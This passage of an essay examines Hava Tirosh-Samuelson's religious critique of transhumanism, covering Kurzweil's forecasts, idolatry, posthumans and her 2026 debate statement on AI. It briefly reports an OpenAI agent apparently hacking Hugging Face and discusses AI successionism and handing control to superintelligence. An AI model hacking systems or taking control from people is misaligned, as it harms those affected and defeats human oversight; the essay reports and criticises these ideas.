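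The resemblance does affect how far we should trust the forecaster. People who badly want to live forever will probably judge the evidence for immortality generously, so their confidence counts for less. That is a good reason to be wary of Kurzweil where he goes beyond his data, as when he decides how much computing power amounts to a singularity. We don't have to trust him on price trends, because anyone can check them. The same caution applies to critics. Tirosh-Samuelson writes in Religion Dispatches that the transhumanist future fills her with "horror and disgust", and allows that this may be a failure of imagination.

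She argues more directly in the Patheos interview that most futuristic scenarios fail and that nobody challenges the forecaster afterwards. Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology who wrote for her 2008 special issue, reported that fewer than a third of 1,500 technological predictions made between 1890 and 1940 worked out, which he thought was worse than tossing a coin. Max More replied that a coin can land in only two ways, whereas a technology can develop in countless ways, so a third might be quite good. He is right about the coin, but a forecast that fails two times in three is still a poor basis for planning to survive death.

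People have checked Kurzweil's predictions, but Tirosh-Samuelson seems to have made a mistake in one of her own checks. In 2016 she reportedly said that he had moved the singularity from 2030 to 2045, which would make him look like a preacher who postpones the end of the world when it doesn't come. But his 2005 book already gives 2045, as does his 2024 book. She may have been thinking of 2029, his date for a machine that passes the Turing test. His date for uploading has slipped, as we have seen, and would have been a better example.

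### An ideal to pursue and never to reach

Her case against utopia is older than the secularist faith thesis and doesn't depend on it. In Religion Dispatches she describes herself as a Jew "committed to the pursuit of the ideal rather than to its realization". In her view, an ideal gives life direction as long as it remains out of reach, but people risk disaster when they mistake it for something they can achieve. She says Judaism gave rise to the utopian impulse but also to thinkers who understood its dangers, and she relies on one of them, Hans Jonas.

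The history behind her criticism is mostly from the early twentieth century. H. G. Wells believed that a scientifically planned welfare state could end human misery, and imagined a small group of benevolent scientists manufacturing a perfect future. Left-wing scientists at Cambridge also believed that science and technology could improve human life. In her view, Nazi eugenics and the Second World War discredited the idea of creating a better world through a "centrally imposed vision".

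She doesn't explain how believing that an ideal is achievable leads to atrocities, and plenty of people have achieved ambitious goals without committing any. One possible link is that if the promised future is good enough, almost any sacrifice of people alive today can seem worth it. Another, implied by her own phrase, is that a central authority imposing its ideal doesn't have to ask for anyone's consent. Neither danger is unique to transhumanism, but a movement that promises immortality and regards present humanity as unfinished has reason to watch for both.

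She also objects that transhumanists seek perfection in performance rather than in moral integrity. In the Patheos interview, she describes perfection as "asymptotic", meaning that people can always come closer to it but never reach it. In her view, it takes virtue and ethical effort, and is above all a matter of relationships. She borrows Martin Buber's term "I-Thou" for encountering another person as a person rather than as a thing to be used ("I-It"). I-Thou encounters soon lapse back into I-It. Becoming perfect would mean sustaining I-Thou relationships over time, while knowing that they cannot last forever.

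She makes a similar point about happiness in the Metanexus essay. For Aristotle, being happy meant that one's life as a whole went well, which required virtue. The utilitarians reduced happiness to pleasure, and transhumanists now propose to engineer that pleasure. She worries that people without anxiety or uncertainty would produce no art or philosophy. She is surely right that a better memory doesn't make anyone kinder, but a person could improve their memory without becoming less kind, and could work on kindness too.

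### The transhumanists' replies

Transhumanists usually answer that they have never wanted perfection. Ten of them contributed to the reply issue of February 2009, according to *Global Spiral Publishes Ten Defenses of Transhumanism* (2009), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Seven were associated with the IEET. Several of the ten challenged Tirosh-Samuelson's fellow contributors rather than her. Russell Blackford replied to Ted Peters in Metanexus' *H+: Trite Truths About Technology* that the critics' truths are trite and that it would be condescending to think most transhumanists don't know them. Michael LaTorra complained in Metanexus' *H+: Transhumanism* that critics often misrepresent the movement, though he thanked Tirosh-Samuelson for hosting the events at Arizona State.

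More was replying to Ihde, who had accused transhumanists of worshipping an "Idol of Paradise", but his reply also applies to Tirosh-Samuelson's argument. Transhumanism, he says, is "about continual improvement, not perfection or paradise". He coined the word "extropia" as an alternative to utopia, for a goal that always remains distant. He distrusts attempts to plan a society from above and points to the many transhumanist writings on the risks of nanotechnology and superintelligent AI. In *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, More likewise finds the meaning of a long life in continuous development instead of a fixed endpoint.

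More and Tirosh-Samuelson both want an ideal that people approach but never reach, though they differ over what ought to improve. Even Kurzweil, in a sentence she quotes twice, says that evolution moves towards God "although never quite reaching this ideal". Her charge that transhumanists think they can realise the ideal fits these statements badly.

It fits the singularity better. More concedes that some "Singularitarians" may be prone to magical thinking, because they expect superhuman intelligence to transform the world almost instantly. He also says that transhumanism isn't about predicting specific futures, which is odd because Kurzweil, its most famous prophet, has named a year for the singularity. More answers that Kurzweil "definitely resists the label" of transhumanist. But Tirosh-Samuelson mostly writes about Kurzweil and Moravec, and a defence of "true" transhumanism that leaves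 them out doesn't defend them against her criticism.

### From secularist faith to techno-idolatry

In 2012 her thesis was largely descriptive, and some transhumanists had said much the same. Gregory Jordan had urged his colleagues in 2006 to define transhumanism as a religion, because religions provide a context for questions of meaning and purpose. *The Paradoxes of Transhumanism* (2021), subtitled "Technological Spirituality or Techno-Idolatry?", argues that transhumanism is idolatry. Transhumanists, she writes, "not only claim to 'play God,' but claim to be god". She finds idolatry in the hope that superintelligent machines will save us and in the public's awe of technology leaders such as Steve Jobs.

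An atheist can agree with Tirosh-Samuelson that Kurzweil has secularised the resurrection of the dead, but only someone who believes in God can agree that he has put a machine in God's place. She also has to show that transhumanists venerate technology rather than merely depend on it, as a diabetic depends on insulin. In the interview she objects to treating technology as "a force of salvation". Kurzweil's hopes arguably do this, but using a hearing implant doesn't.

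Sherbert (2025), in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry*, objects that she confuses an idol with a fetish, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. An idol replaces God, so the worshipper looks no further. A fetish is a made object that people invest with power because it points to something absent. He argues that Judaism has such objects too, such as tefillin, the small boxes of Torah passages that worshippers bind to their bodies. They direct attention to God without being thought to contain him. AI or a brain implant can similarly stand for a hope that remains open, and it becomes an idol only when people treat it as the final fulfilment of that hope.

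The distinction is useful, but it does little to defend Kurzweil, and Tirosh-Samuelson and her critic nearly agree about the singularity. Sherbert himself gives the confident date of 2045 as an example of a fetish hardening into an idol. Derrida's messianic promise, which must always remain "to come", is also very close to Tirosh-Samuelson's ideal, which people should pursue but never claim to have reached.

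His other complaint, that she treats a varied movement as one, is stronger. He says she admitted in 2018 that transhumanism was too diverse to generalise about easily, but generalised anyway. She can appeal to More, who writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that it is "a little daring" to speak of a single philosophy, but still identifies central themes that give the movement its identity. That justifies criticising the wish to overcome human limits as a transhumanist idea, but not attributing a belief in machine gods to everyone who shares the wish.

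### Transhumanists who believe in God

The Mormon Transhumanist Association denies that religion and transhumanism conflict. In 2006 it became the World Transhumanist Association's first religious affiliate. Tirosh-Samuelson explains that Mormons believe people can progress eternally towards godhood, that God progresses too, and that people take the knowledge they gain on earth into the next life. For such believers, technology can be a means that God has provided. Christian transhumanists cited by Sherbert see enhancement as an extension of God's creative work. Other transhumanists agree with Tirosh-Samuelson that the two conflict. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge predicts that technological immortality will put religions "largely out of business".

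In the Metanexus essay, she says that the Mormon church endorses transhumanism, but she is confusing the church with an independent association. She replies to the Mormons that their religion demands service to others and education, whereas transhumanists have yet to turn their ideas into social action. This criticizes how transhumanists behave, and a Mormon transhumanist could accept it and start putting those ideas into social action.

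She has a deeper objection to the hope of becoming gods. In most forms of Judaism, she says, people should imitate God but cannot be God, though she acknowledges that ideas of deification occur in the ancient Enoch literature and in Jewish mysticism. But Mormons hoped for godhood long before computers. If that hope is idolatrous, the fault lies in Mormon theology and has little to do with the technology.

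Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, responded to her *In Pursuit of Perfection* with *The Technology of Holiness* in the same 2018 issue of *Theology and Science*. When Ted Peters later asked him about a Catholic transhumanism, in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 12*, he answered yes and no. He thinks humanity can and should become more ethical, but he is as wary as she is of using technology to manipulate people into a utopian ideal. He compares this with the unselfish "communist man" of the last century, who never appeared "because he was impossible".

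## What does she say about superintelligent machines replacing humans?

Tirosh-Samuelson objects to the plan to replace humans with machines, whereas most warnings about superintelligence concern an accident, in which people build a machine to serve them and then cannot stop it from doing something else. Even if machines took over in the orderly way Moravec imagined, she would call it the planned obsolescence of humanity, a term from manufacturing for designing a product so that customers will soon have to replace it.

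Ted Peters introduces her 2026 debate statement, published on his Substack, with the news that an OpenAI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which he compares to a tiger escaping from a zoo. Her statement doesn't mention the attack or the danger of rogue machines. Tighter control over AI wouldn't answer her objection, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still help its owners leave humanity behind.

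"Obsolete" can mean several things, and the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes at least four forms of human obsolescence in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*. A typist whose trade disappears is obsolete as a typist but goes on living. At Chautauqua in 2016, Tirosh-Samuelson clearly meant extinction, since she said that the human species would "disappear". In her 2026 statement, she says only that human-machine hybrids will eventually make biological humans obsolete, which leaves open whether people would die out or survive but no longer matter.

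### Glasses and successors

Other speakers at Chautauqua that week had presented AI and robotic bodies as the latest step in a history that runs from stone tools to smartphones. According to The Chautauquan Daily, she replied by distinguishing two kinds of transcendence. She accepts "horizontal" transcendence, which makes modest improvements to the human condition, as glasses do, but rejects "vertical" transcendence, which tries to end that condition and turn the species into something else.

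She takes much the same position in an earlier essay published in Religion Dispatches. She says that we shouldn't reject new technology outright, because much of it relieves suffering, but that scientists alone shouldn't decide our technological future. She wants philosophers, historians, theologians and social scientists to take part.

The distinction is easier to apply to goals than to devices. An electrode that calms the tremor of Parkinson's disease is horizontal. Kurzweil's link between the neocortex and the cloud might begin with similar electrodes, and each new model might improve memory only slightly more than the last. A long series of these upgrades might end the human condition even though no single one would. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) draws almost the same line, accepting pacemakers and cochlear implants but not technologies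 that would turn us into "something completely different". Torres doesn't say where the line falls either.

Some critics doubt that there is a stable human condition to protect. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) points out that farming reshaped our jaws by changing our diet. That is a good reason not to treat the present human body as sacred, but it doesn't make all changes equivalent. Moravec's Age of Mind would end the human condition and glasses don't, even if nobody can say exactly where the line between them is. The distinction is vaguest for brain implants, where people may need it most.

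### What if the successors were better than us?

Some people want machines to take over because they expect the machines to be better. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls such a machine a "worthy successor". Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes him defining it as a machine with such great abilities and moral worth that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government". A Vox reporter attended his invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, whose guests included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher from a major AI company told her that human extinction would be acceptable because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

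Faggella starts from the view that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it. If AI could carry it much further, and experience kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he thinks we should let it.

Tirosh-Samuelson can answer that people's worth comes from being created in God's image, so a machine that outperforms them cannot take it away. Readers who don't share her faith can also reject the argument for replacing humans. Even if more consciousness would be good, creating it doesn't require anyone to disappear, just as having a cleverer second child gives parents no reason to get rid of the first.

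But that reply also weakens her case, because it suggests that humans and posthumans could live side by side. Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion, likewise says in Ted Peters' *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer* (2026) that posthumans wouldn't have to make humans obsolete, just as an oak, a sparrow and a person can each be precious in God's creation. He also warns that concern for human dignity can become the belief that only beings like us matter.

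The people Tirosh-Samuelson criticises are often less hopeful about living side by side. According to Torres, the Google co-founder Larry Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing for resources until "the best would win". Torres also quotes Kurzweil saying that anyone who refuses to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". A biologist at the New York symposium expected only a select group to make the transition.

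Others say that nobody would be replaced, because the posthumans would be us. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that reaching our full potential would probably mean "being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". This seems to be the more common hope. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that most people in Silicon Valley who look forward to posthumans want them to be transformed human beings, and that many reject handing the world to separate machines. If everyone freely chose to be transformed, Tirosh-Samuelson would have to rely on her arguments about embodiment and mortality. But if some people refused and could no longer compete, the change would be planned obsolescence for them, which is a strong objection even for someone who thinks uploading would work.

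Her oldest argument about machines and persons needs updating. In the Religion Dispatches essay she wrote that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but "cannot even recognize the face of Gary Kasparov". Ordinary phones can now recognise their owner's face. Any argument based on what machines cannot yet do is likely to become outdated as they improve.

But she meant the face as a symbol of what is rich and unique in a person, and matching a face, as a phone does, requires no concern for the person. Edward Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, makes a similar point without theology. He notes that when a robot won a half marathon in Beijing, the crowd cheered, but the robot's face showed no pride or exhaustion. This is also a problem for Faggella, because if his successors only behaved as though they had experiences, handing the world to them would put out the torch he wants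 to pass on. If they did have experiences, Tirosh-Samuelson could no longer say that nobody was there, but she could still ask why they should replace humans.

### Her statement of summer 2026

Peters asked his contributors to debate whether society should support the advance of AI "for enhancing humanity and even generating a posthuman species". Tirosh-Samuelson argued that it should not. She says she fully agrees with Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and quotes a sentence as if it came from the encyclical. But the sentence is the debate's motion with "not" added. Mercer's contribution contains the motion word for word, so the wording is almost certainly Peters's, not the Pope's.

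The encyclical is nevertheless close to her view. Peters quotes a passage in which Leo warns against an outlook that "devalues human limits and promises a purely technical form of salvation". Leo also approves of technology that serves a human-centred vision. When he presented the encyclical in May, he said AI "needs to be disarmed", according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Tirosh-Samuelson asks for careful regulation instead, and fears that even this may come too late.

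She describes the spread of AI as the triumph of transhumanism. First AI will produce enhanced, "transhuman" people, and then these will turn into posthuman hybrids of human and machine. Most of the statement, though, is about harm that she thinks AI is already doing:

- In politics, it has created a class of "tech oligarchs" with unprecedented power, and authoritarian governments use it to watch and oppress their critics.
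- In the economy, it has destroyed jobs, alienated people from their work, and made exploitation and fraud easier.
- In society and culture, it has increased inequality, deception, violence and loneliness, and has made young people less creative and less able to think for themselves. She adds that AI in social media has made people of all ages aggressive and short of empathy.
- It also uses up water and rare-earth minerals, which worsens the ecological crisis.

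She makes one exception. In medicine, she says, AI has worked in a "life-affirming way".

The statement is short and gives no figures for any of this, but Torres offers some evidence on education. At the end of 2025, Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. That suggests the practice was widely known, but many students may have had the same classmate in mind, and a show of hands does not measure whether students think less well than they used to.

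In her 2021 essay, she explained more fully how the damage comes about. As Sherbert summarises it, technology companies collect and sell the personal data that people voluntarily hand over. People become "raw material for tech corporations", an idea she takes from Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism". She called algorithms the "new masters of the universe" because they displace both workers and human judgement. She also feared that disinformation and automated control would weaken democracy until tyranny by algorithm merged with ordinary tyranny. Her complaints about companies are connected to her complaint about uploading, since both the companies and the pattern view treat a person as information.

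In 2026 she sums up the danger as a choice between "robotism" and humanism, which the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm posed in *The Sane Society* (1955). Fromm feared that civilisation would end in destruction or "robotization", and she says his prophecy has come true. But Fromm was mainly worried that people would become like robots, which could happen without robots or posthumans replacing them. His warning therefore fits her complaints about work, loneliness and education better than her prediction about the end of biological humanity.

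She wants people to learn about AI and transhumanism so that they can regulate the technology intelligently. She argues that critics should concentrate on the makers of AI, who are "not gods" and must answer for the damage they have done. She also thinks governments should tax technology companies to repair that damage, and compensate people who have lost their livelihoods or whose work the companies used without permission to train AI. She wants a "scathing critique" of transhumanism itself, which she calls "necrophilous", or drawn to death.

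Someone could support taxes and compensation without sharing her view of transhumanism, and even OpenAI has called for changes to the tax system. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that the company published a 13-page paper on preparing for superintelligence in April 2026, which proposed rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day. Critics called the company's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Tirosh-Samuelson wants the companies to pay for harm they have already caused, whereas OpenAI presents its proposals as preparation for future disruption.

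### Gouw's rebuttal

Arvin Gouw, who replied to her in the same post, first objects that she conflates AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism. AI that helps doctors diagnose cancer isn't posthumanism. Gene therapy doesn't replace humanity, and a neural implant that restores movement to a paralysed person is a treatment. He is right about her statement, although her exception for medicine shows she sees some of the difference. Her own distinction between horizontal and vertical transcendence would have helped here, but she doesn't use it.

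Gouw also accuses her of the determinism she condemns in others. Transhumanists believe that progress is inevitable, and her account of AI leading to enhanced humans, then posthumans, and finally the end of *Homo sapiens* makes that sequence sound just as inevitable. The criticism fits her description of the future but not her conclusion, where she quotes Deuteronomy's command to choose life and calls the outcome "our choice and our responsibility". She also supports regulation, which would be pointless if she thought nothing could change the result.

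His third point is that inequality, misinformation and exploitation are much older than AI. He blames concentrated capital, militarism and failures of regulation, among other things, and suggests asking who owns AI, who benefits from it and who bears the risks. In Sherbert's summary of the 2021 essay, Tirosh-Samuelson herself said that digital technology had intensified social ills rather than caused them. That claim was more careful than her 2026 one, and it would justify much the same policies, because a company that makes an old problem worse can still owe compensation for its share of the harm.

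Gouw's last objection, which came up in connection with life extension, is that her idea of human nature is too static. He follows the Protestant theologian Karl Barth in starting from Jesus Christ, who he believes shows what God intends human beings to become, rather than from human nature as it is now. This is unlikely to persuade a Jewish thinker. Gouw also repeats Barth's warning against confusing history with God's plan.

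Gouw says that his comments "do not actually constitute a rebuttal" and calls Tirosh-Samuelson his teacher in many ways. He agrees that transhumanism can become "Pelagian self-salvation", the belief that people can save themselves without God's grace. He also accepts that technological progress is not moral progress, and that we should judge AI by its effects on vulnerable people and on the common good. They disagree mainly about whether AI as a whole fails that standard.

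### Did transhumanism produce AI?

The dates contradict Tirosh-Samuelson's claim that "Transhumanism gave us AI". The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, used the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Huxley's "transhumanism" followed in 1957, and More's systematic doctrine only in the late 1980s. Her own chronology in Religion Dispatches places Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, after More. She also describes transhumanism there as an attempt to make sense of ideas based on the technological advances of the late twentieth century, which implies that the technology came first. Even the 2026 statement traces AI to the "cybernetic revolution of the 1950s".

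It is more plausible that transhumanist hopes later motivated some of the people who funded and directed AI. Torres notes that Page personally recruited Kurzweil to Google in 2012. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is an even better example. In *The Merge* (2017), he wrote that humans and machines had already begun to merge, through phones and social media, and that this "probably cannot be stopped". He said humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. They could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman thought a merger was probably the best case, because two species that both wanted to dominate would come into conflict. According to Torres, he had told *The New Yorker* a year earlier that he would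 love to have his brain uploaded.

This supports her claims about the ambitions of AI's makers, but it cannot show that those ambitions produced the technology, because a company can build a chatbot for profit regardless of what its chief executive hopes to become.

Altman now speaks differently. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that on 18 November he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea". Twelve days later he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

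The change is greatest on the question of inevitability. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Altman and Brockman now say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). That at least treats it as something people can decline to build. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses their proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

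Even a strict version of the proposal wouldn't satisfy Tirosh-Samuelson, because the limits are relative. Faisal reports that OpenAI would let them loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. If people enhanced their minds with implants, the machines could become smarter too. The proposal could therefore keep people in control without ensuring that they remain human, since it is compatible with the merger that Altman described in a 2017 essay. His new company is working on links between brains and AI, which Dazed's *Braaains* connects with that essay, though this doesn't prove that he still wants the merger.

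Elon Musk was blunter in October 2026, when he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers thought Musk was endorsing the replacement of humanity.

Other people in the AI companies expect humans to survive but lose control. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab told her he would prefer another outcome but saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. According to Connor Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo has estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports it, but Williams doubts the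 denial because of what Amodei and other Anthropic leaders have written and said. Teslo's estimate doesn't show how many want humanity replaced, because someone can accept rule by AI and still expect people to go on living in their own bodies.
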